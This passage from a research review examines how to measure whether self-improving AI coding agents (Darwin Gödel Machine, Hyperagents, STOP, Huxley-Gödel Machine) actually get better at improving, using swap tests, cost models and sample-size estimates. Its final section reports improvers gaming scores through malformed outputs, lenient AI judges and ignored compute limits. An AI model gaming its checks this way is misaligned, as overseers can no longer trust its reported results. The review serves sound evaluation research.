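These invented numbers produce a curve much like the Darwin Gödel Machine's, with fast early progress and a score of about 50 per cent after 80 attempts. The gain per attempt falls by a factor of about 40 between the second row and the sixth, even though the last attempt is, on average, exactly as good as the first.

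New records also become rarer, whatever distribution the scores follow. If the attempts are independent and there are no ties, each of the first n is equally likely to be the best, so the nth attempt sets a record with probability 1/n. Eighty attempts produce about five records on average, half of them in the first six attempts.

This can't be the whole explanation for Robeyns and colleagues' curve. Independent attempts would score about the same on average early and late, but the first four scores on the curve were the lowest of the 16. If the order were random, that would happen once in 1,820 times, so the agent's changes evidently accumulated. However, Zhang and colleagues' comparison shows that a fixed improver also accumulates gains if it starts each time from a good earlier version. A rising average alone therefore doesn't show that the improver got better.

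Picking the best result also exaggerates the gain, because luck often helps produce the top score. If ten agents each have a true success rate of 50 per cent on a 50-task test, the highest score is expected to be up to 11 points above that rate. Zhang and colleagues' best agent on Polyglot scored 38.0 per cent on the small set of tasks used during the run, but 30.7 per cent on the full test. The starting agent scored about 14 per cent on both, so the small set was not simply easier, and the gain was almost a third smaller on the full test.

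Cunningham and Shetty mention that some of autoresearch's successful changes altered the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. A lucky seed can improve one result without improving the method.

### Ceilings, frozen models and easy fixes

The highest achievable score on a test may be far below 100 per cent. In one of Robeyns and colleagues' tests, the agent has to find where a program defines a certain name. The best score of the run was 43 per cent, which they blame on poor data, since some of the definitions were in software that was missing from the test. The SWE-bench scores flattened at around 50 per cent, but they flattened when measured in odds as well as in percentage points, so a ceiling on the test is probably not the main reason.

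The underlying model also limits the gains. Robeyns and colleagues ran their system on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The initial system averaged 76 per cent, and rewriting the scaffold helped very little. The model o3-mini scored 87 and 79 per cent on the two tests by itself. In many runs the main agent passed the question to o3-mini, so a better scaffold could add little. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the new reasoning steps disrupted the model's own reasoning.

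A different model can raise the plateau. When Zhang and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the scaffold that had reached 50 per cent on SWE-bench, the score rose to 59.5 per cent without further iterations. In the starting scaffold, the newer model scored only 19 per cent, about the same as the old one. The newer model could evidently use tools that the starting scaffold lacked.

The results on Polyglot were less encouraging. The system developed its scaffold there with o3-mini, whose score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The same scaffold raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score only from 35.6 to 36.8 per cent. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the improvements carry over to other models, but a gain of about one point could easily be due to chance.

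Agents also tend to make the easiest improvements first. Zhang and colleagues deliberately started with a simple agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The editing tool could only display or replace a whole file. Later agents learned to view selected lines and replace short passages, a large improvement that can be made only once.

More polished agents have fewer such faults to fix. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* reports that Live-SWE-agent, which writes new tools for itself while it works, rose from 70.6 to 75.4 per cent on SWE-bench. MemCoder, which refines a memory of past code changes, rose from 68.4 to 77.8. These gains multiply the odds of success by 1.3 and 1.6, compared with 4 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 5.5 for the Self-Improving Coding Agent. The comparison is rough because the models and sets of tasks differ.

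An agent may also stop finding improvements because it keeps returning to its first ideas. Robeyns and colleagues found that a poor early suggestion, such as caching open files, often led to a series of variations on the same idea. *DarwinX* (2026) gives this as a reason agents that follow a single line of descent plateau. Many good changes may then still be available, and a search that maintains several lines might find them.

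### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty turn the idea of easy fixes into a mathematical model. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. An agent picks quickly but can reach only the low branches, while people pick slowly and can reach everything. The share of apples left on the tree is

λe<sup>−r<sub>H</sub>x<sub>H</sub> − r<sub>A</sub>x<sub>A</sub></sup> + (1 − λ)e<sup>−r<sub>H</sub>x<sub>H</sub></sup>

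Here λ is the share of apples the agent can reach (unrelated to the λ in Jones's equation). Spending is x<sub>H</sub> on people and x<sub>A</sub> on the agent, and they find apples at rates r<sub>H</sub> and r<sub>A</sub>. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high apples, which only people can pick.

Suppose the agent can reach 30 per cent of the apples and finds them ten times as fast as people do for the same money (r<sub>A</sub> = 1 and r<sub>H</sub> = 0.1). The table gives the share of apples picked:

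| Units of spending | Agent alone | People alone | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 10% | 19% |
| 2 | 26% | 18% | 27% |
| 3 | 29% | 26% | 34% |
| 5 | 30% | 39% | 46% |
| 10 | 30% | 63% | 67% |

The agent leads at first, but people overtake it after about 3.4 units of money. The best plan is to spend the first 1.35 units on the agent and the rest on people. By the time of the switch, the agent has made about three quarters of the improvements it can make, and further money gains more when spent on people.

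If a stronger model takes over and can find half of the possible improvements instead of 30 per cent, the gain curve becomes steep again. The new agent can quickly find up to another 20 per cent of them, minus those that people have already made, before its curve flattens too. In Prime Intellect's speedrun tests, stronger models got further from the same starting point, which fits this prediction.

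In the models from earlier sections, better AI speeds up research for as long as people or AI systems keep using it. In the apple-picking model, each new agent brings a single jump, after which human researchers continue at the same proportional rate. Cunningham and Shetty still expect overall progress to look fairly smooth, because new AI models appear often, developers keep changing the scaffolds, and human discoveries create new openings for agents.

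They estimate that in March 2026 an agent could improve a well-optimised algorithm by as much as a professional could in about a week, though elsewhere in the same note they say about a month. They call their reading of the evidence "very loose".

The apple-picking model assumes that the tree stays the same while the agent works. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, however, one change could make others possible, and many later improvements descended from agent 24. An agent that builds a better tool may reach higher branches without a new underlying AI model. The apple-picking model also leaves out the help that agents give human researchers and any shortage of compute for experiments. It explains why a curve can flatten quickly, but it doesn't establish that every agent's curve must flatten quickly.

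### When improvements go into the next model

In a second version of the model, the apples (improvements) picked by one generation of agents go into training the next, which can then reach higher. Cunningham and Shetty assume that each generation picks everything within its reach. The result then depends on how many unpicked apples lie just above the old limit and how much each adds to the next agent's reach.

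Suppose the tree is 100 units tall, and a new agent reaches 10 units higher than the last and finds 8 per cent of all the apples there. If each per cent adds 1.5 units of reach, the next agent gains 12 units, and the one after that gains 14.4 if the branches are equally dense. If those first 10 units hold only 5 per cent of the apples, the next gain is 7.5 units, and the gains keep shrinking. The ratio of each gain to the previous one, 1.2 with dense branches and 0.75 with sparse ones, corresponds to the multiplication factor k in the chain reaction.

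Within each generation, the gain curve flattens whether the gains from one generation to the next are growing or shrinking, because every agent runs out of improvements within its reach. A curve from a single generation therefore doesn't show which is happening. Cunningham and Shetty's condition for explosive growth is that each doubling of METR's time horizon must lead to improvements that bring more than one doubling in the next generation.

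The decaying curve in Robeyns and colleagues' experiment supports the narrower conclusion that this loop, with this model and this set of permitted edits, was not accelerating over those 15 iterations. The cost per task stayed roughly level while the gains shrank in both points and odds. This is useful evidence against the idea that any agent able to rewrite its own code will improve faster and faster.

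Other systems allow more kinds of edits. In two of them, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, the agent can also change the procedure that produces the modifications, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). Others retrain the model itself. In Absolute Zero, a model trains on problems it sets itself, and *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* reports that its score on the programming test LiveCodeBench rose from 19.9 to 31.7 per cent. Two scores are too few to show whether the gains were growing or shrinking.

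Google's AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that runs on Gemini models, comes closer to a loop in which an agent improves its own model. Cunningham and Shetty report that it made a key program used in Gemini's training 23 per cent faster and recovered 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity through better scheduling. These gains can help train a better Gemini, but they don't measure how much better the next AlphaEvolve becomes at finding improvements.

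To measure returns per improvement cycle, researchers would need a curve across several generations of models, with the gain and effort recorded for each. If training each generation takes three months, ten generations would take two and a half years. Small models that train in hours would provide the data much sooner, though their returns might not match those of leading models.

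## Testing whether the improver itself has improved

An agent can get better at its tasks without getting better at improving agents. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) manually adapted the Darwin Gödel Machine to predict whether conferences would accept research papers and to write the scoring rules from which a simulated robot learns to move. On the prediction task, the starting agent scored zero and the best agents reached a median of 59 per cent. They then took an agent from each of the five runs and had it improve an agent for a third task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. After 50 attempts, the median gain was zero.

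Even an improver that never changes can keep raising the score for a long time, as runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine with a fixed improver showed.

### One starting agent, two improvers

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, describe a comparison that isolates the improver, which they call a swap test. Researchers can run it in five steps:

1. Save a copy of the first improver and a copy of a later one, and let neither change during the test.
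2. Give both the same starting agent to improve, in separate runs.
3. Allow both the same budget, including what they spend on failed attempts.
4. Score the resulting agents on tasks that neither improver has seen and that nobody used to choose between versions.
5. Repeat the runs and compare the average gains.

The shared starting agent is essential because a later improver normally works on a later agent, which has fewer easy faults left. Suppose researchers test two improvers on a weak agent that solves 20 per cent of its tasks and on a strong one that solves 50 per cent:

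| Starting agent | Gain with the first improver | Gain with the later improver |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (20%) | 14 points | 17 points |
| Strong (50%) | 3 points | 5 points |

The later improver does better than the first with either agent, but further improvements have become much harder to find. An ordinary run would not show this, because it would produce only two of the four numbers, the first improver's 14 points on the weak agent and the later improver's 5 points on the strong one. On its own, the drop from 14 to 5 could suggest that the improver had got worse.

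The later improver passes the swap test here, but the return per cycle has fallen from 14 points to 5. The return rises only if the improver gets better faster than the work gets harder. Sunehag similarly points out that reaching a fixed level of performance can become easier without making a comparable further improvement any easier.

A single swap test also can't show that improvers are getting better at an increasing rate. For that, Chen and colleagues require a series of swap tests with growing differences, along with the total cost. If a third improver gained 19 points on the weak agent, the steps between improvers would be 3 points and then 2, so the improvers would still be getting better, but more slowly.

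Few researchers have run the test. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that described their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of these, 26 claimed to have produced a better improver and 23 of the 26 reported some related comparison, but only 4 compared an earlier and a later improver from the same starting point with the same budget.

A common substitute is to run the whole system twice, once with an improver that changes and once with a fixed one. *SelfSearch* (2026) reports this comparison on SWE-bench. Keeping the improver fixed lowered the average success rate by 1.7 points with a GPT model and 2.9 points with a DeepSeek model, far less than the 11 points in the Darwin Gödel Machine. In one line of descent, the fixed improver did slightly better. This design tests whether letting the improver change helps over a full run. But the two improvers soon work on different agents,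 so the result doesn't measure how much better the final improver is than the first.

### How many runs a small difference needs

Language models give different answers each time, and an early lucky change can affect a whole run. Suppose researchers run each improver five times on the weak agent and get these gains in points:

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First improver | 11 | 20 | 13 | 18 | 8 | 14 |
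| Later improver | 15 | 24 | 12 | 21 | 13 | 17 |

The later improver leads by 3 points, but the standard deviation between runs is about 5 points for each improver. The 95 per cent interval for the difference is about −4 to +10, so the later improver could be slightly worse or much better.

A standard rule gives the number of runs needed for each improver:

n ≈ 16(s/d)<sup>2</sup>

Here s is the standard deviation between runs and d is the true difference. With this many runs, researchers have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if they accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. With s at 5 points, the rule gives:

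| True difference | Runs for each improver |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 |
| 3 points | 44 |
| 2 points | 100 |
| 1 point | 400 |

Detecting the 3-point difference therefore takes 88 runs in all. These would cost $44,000 at $500 a run, or $1.9 million at $22,000 a run, the price of the Darwin Gödel Machine's full run on SWE-bench. Cost probably helps explain why only 22 per cent of the 90 studies reran the whole loop at least twice and checked the results independently.

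Adding test tasks can reduce the noise with fewer resources than adding runs. Suppose true differences between runs have a standard deviation of 3 points, and a test of only 140 tasks adds random error of 4 points. Together they give the 5 points in the example, because 3<sup>2</sup> + 4<sup>2</sup> = 5<sup>2</sup>. With 1,000 tasks, the random error drops to about 1.5 points and the total to 3.4, so 20 runs per improver are enough instead of 44.

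### The Self-Taught Optimizer

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment of this kind. Their first improver was a short program that asked a language model for better versions of another program and kept the one with the highest score. They then used the improver to improve its own code. They scored each new improver by the programs it produced, so the selection favoured skill at improving.

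The main test task was a puzzle about strings of ten bits. A hidden rule labels each string by whether certain bits contain an odd or even number of ones, but some of the labels are wrong. The program has to work out the correct labels for new strings. Zelikman and colleagues tested the improvers on 50 puzzles that had not been used in the selection.

The outcome depended on the language model. In five runs with GPT-4, the average score rose over successive rounds of self-improvement. It fell with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. The initial score did not predict this difference, since the first improver had scored higher with GPT-3.5 (65 per cent) than with GPT-4 (61 per cent). Only three of the 25 runs with GPT-3.5 brought an improvement of at least 3 per cent. GPT-3.5 sometimes proposed changes that did no harm to a short puzzle program but damaged the improver's own code.

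Zelikman and colleagues also gave the first improver and one that had been through four rounds the same starting programs for five new tasks, with GPT-4 as the model for both:

| Task | Starting program | First improver | Later improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing grids of text | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| Satisfying logical formulas | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
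| Splitting a network in two | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| The bit puzzle without wrong labels | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

The later improver did better on all five, which is good evidence that it had become better at improving programs in general. But Zelikman and colleagues had picked it for its good results, so a typical improver after four rounds might do worse.

An improver that gets better at improving other programs need not get better at improving itself. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes a test for this. Researchers have an updated improver revise itself twice, once with the knowledge it gained from earlier repairs and once without it. If the knowledge helps, the revision made with it should be better than the one made without it. It must also outperform the improver that wrote it.

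### An agent's score and its descendants' scores

A system that keeps many agents has to predict which ones will have the best descendants when it chooses parents. The Darwin Gödel Machine and the Self-Improving Coding Agent base this prediction on an agent's own test score. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025), by Wenyi Wang, Piotr Piękos and others, tests how well that works. For every agent in a finished run, Wang's team compared the measure used to choose parents with the best score among that agent's descendants.

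An agent's own score is a poor guide to what its descendants will achieve. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation between the two was 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 0.44 for the Self-Improving Coding Agent, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. On Polyglot, the correlations were 0.38 and 0.27.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead pools the results of an agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 12 of 20 tasks and its descendants solve 20 of 40, while agent B solves 9 of 20 and its descendants 29 of 40. The pooled success rates are 53 per cent for A and 63 per cent for B, so the system is more likely to pick B as the next parent. With pooled rates, the correlation was 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. To avoid a circular result, Wang's team left out the branch that contained the best descendant. Both correlations give more weight to agents with more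 test results. Without that weighting, the SWE-bench figure falls to 0.51, only slightly higher than the 0.44 for the Self-Improving Coding Agent.

The team then gave all three systems the same starting agent, which solved 40 per cent of the 60 tasks, and the same limit of 800 task attempts. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7 per cent, the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3 and the Self-Improving Coding Agent 50.0. The first two were only two tasks apart, and the Self-Improving Coding Agent got stuck in repeated errors after 360 attempts. The Huxley-Gödel Machine had a clearer advantage in processor time, using 517 hours compared with 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

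This experiment compares ways of choosing parents, not an early improver with a later one. Even a perfect record of descendants can't isolate the improver's effect, because descendants inherit their ancestor's code. A good agent may have successful descendants because they start from a better program. A swap test removes this advantage by having the improver work on another agent's code.

### Improvement within 50 attempts

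*Hyperagents* comes closer to isolating the improver. A hyperagent is a program with two parts, a task agent that does a job and a meta agent, the improver, that can rewrite both parts. Zhang and colleagues measure the improver's skill with improvement@k, the gain in test score from the starting agent to the best agent that a fixed improver produces in k attempts. They choose the best agent on one set of tasks and measure the gain on another.

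They first let hyperagents evolve on the paper and robot jobs, then tested them on mathematics grading, which was new to them. By moving the two parts separately, they could see which one mattered. The table gives the median gain over five runs of 50 attempts:

| Improver | Starting task agent | Gain in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | original | 0 | 0 to 13 |
| original | evolved | 10 | 0 to 56 |
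| evolved | original | 62 | 55 to 66 |
| evolved | evolved | 63 | 54 to 63 |

The first and third rows amount to a swap test, in which the evolved improver performs much better. It had added a record of past results and a memory of which changes had worked, and both were useful in the new field.

The size of the gain is harder to interpret. The starting agents scored zero because their answers were in the wrong format, so part of the 62 points came from fixing the format. The wide interval in the second row suggests that the original improver sometimes fixed it too and then did well. The budget was also set in attempts rather than tokens, and an improver that consults a long memory may use more tokens per attempt.

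Two further results point to a smaller advantage. When Zhang and colleagues allowed 200 attempts and let the improvers keep changing, the evolved hyperagents reached 64 per cent and the original one 61. The difference was not statistically significant, so much of the earlier lead was a head start. They also gave an evolved improver a competent, human-designed grader to improve. After 200 attempts, the grader's accuracy on the full test had risen from 56.1 to 60.1 per cent. A swap test starting from that grader would be more informative than one starting from an agent that can't format its answers, but it would also need runs with the original improver.

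Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement. The underlying language model, the tasks and the main procedure for choosing parents stayed fixed.

### Successive models on the same code

Anthropic's speed test also applies the design to language models, giving each new Claude model the same training program to speed up. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 to about 52 times with Claude Mythos Preview, or from 1.6 to 5.7 doublings of speed.

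Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and that it does not mean training is that much faster in real use. Comparing models is more informative, because they are all given the same code and tested with the same checks. On this task, the newer model is a much stronger improver than the older one.

The series does not show that the loop is closed. In a closed loop, Opus 4's improvements would have produced Mythos Preview. But Anthropic's staff chose most of the research problems and judged the results, and the company had new data and more compute. These inputs could have produced a better model and a rising series even if Claude had contributed nothing to the research.

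Measuring what the loop added requires knowing how good the new model would have been without Claude's help. Suppose the same staff, with the same data and chips but no AI assistance, would have built a model that reached 40 times. The loop would then account for the step from 40 to 52, and the other inputs for the step from 3 to 40. If their model would have reached only 5 times, the loop would account for most of the progress. Nobody has built such a comparison model. Burtsev makes the same criticism of research benchmarks in general, which do not yet show how a more capable AI changes the productivity of later AI development.

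A laboratory could try this on a small scale by randomly assigning research teams to work with an older or a newer model, giving them the same data, chips and time, and having each team build a small successor. Running the speed test on the successors would then show whether a better improver leads to a better next improver.

The speed test also doesn't measure how well a model chooses what to work on. Anthropic tested this using 129 moments in which a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. A Claude model, shown how each session ended, judged whether the person or the tested model had proposed the better next step. It preferred the tested model's proposal 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. But on 127 other moments, when the person's choice had been good, it preferred the models' proposals only about 20 per cent of the time.

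### What spoils the comparison

Improvers may find ways to raise the score without doing the job. In one of Zelikman and colleagues' experiments, a program returned its predictions in an unexpected shape, and the scoring code reported an accuracy of more than 1,000 per cent. The error could easily have gone unnoticed if the figure had been plausible. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that 69 per cent of 45 recent systems rely on targets a machine can check, such as answer keys or test suites. These targets avoid the biases of an AI judge, but the scoring code can still contain errors like the one above. AI judges can also be unreliable. Chen and colleagues cite a system whose own judge accepted more and more of its answers while accuracy on a hidden test stayed the same.

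Time limits can hide losses too. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that a score measured under a time limit can rise with every accepted update while the score without the limit falls. An agent might solve 60 of 100 tasks within five minutes and another 30 if it has an hour. A new version that solves 62 within five minutes but only 20 more within the hour would pass the short test, although its total has dropped from 90 to 82. The paper recommends occasionally retesting with a longer time limit.

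Test tasks may also leak into training data. The risk is greater when researchers compare successive language models, because a newer model may have seen the tasks or published solutions to them. In a swap test where both improvers use the same language model, both benefit from the leak, though not necessarily to the same extent. Even without a leak, selecting an agent by its score on known tasks can favour one that improves more on those tasks than on others. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent gained 8.2 points on the SWE-bench tasks used to select it and 5.3 points on unseen tasks from a related test.

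Unequal budgets can make an improver look better when it has only used more compute. Zelikman and colleagues found that when they did not strictly enforce limits on calls to the language model, programs that ignored the limits scored higher and were therefore more likely to be selected. *Dalek* (2026) cites a study in which automatically rewriting scaffolds did not consistently beat using more compute on each task when both methods had the same budget and feedback. The experiments in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) therefore gave every agent the same evaluation budget.

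Equal budgets during the test do not account for the cost of developing the later improver. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) counts discovering and assessing the new method as part of the improvement budget. If a laboratory spends $20,000 developing an improver that saves $500 per run, it breaks even after 40 runs. The swap test measures the improver's skill, but the return on the whole cycle also depends on that $20,000.

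A gain may never reach the next generation. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) requires evidence that the successor inherits the change, uses it, and still shows the gain when researchers test it. Anthropic describes a project in which Claude agents worked on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers, while two people had closed 23 per cent in about a week. The budgets were unequal, since the agents had 800 cumulative hours and used about $18,000 of compute. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic releases, which would have to carry the gain into the next cycle.
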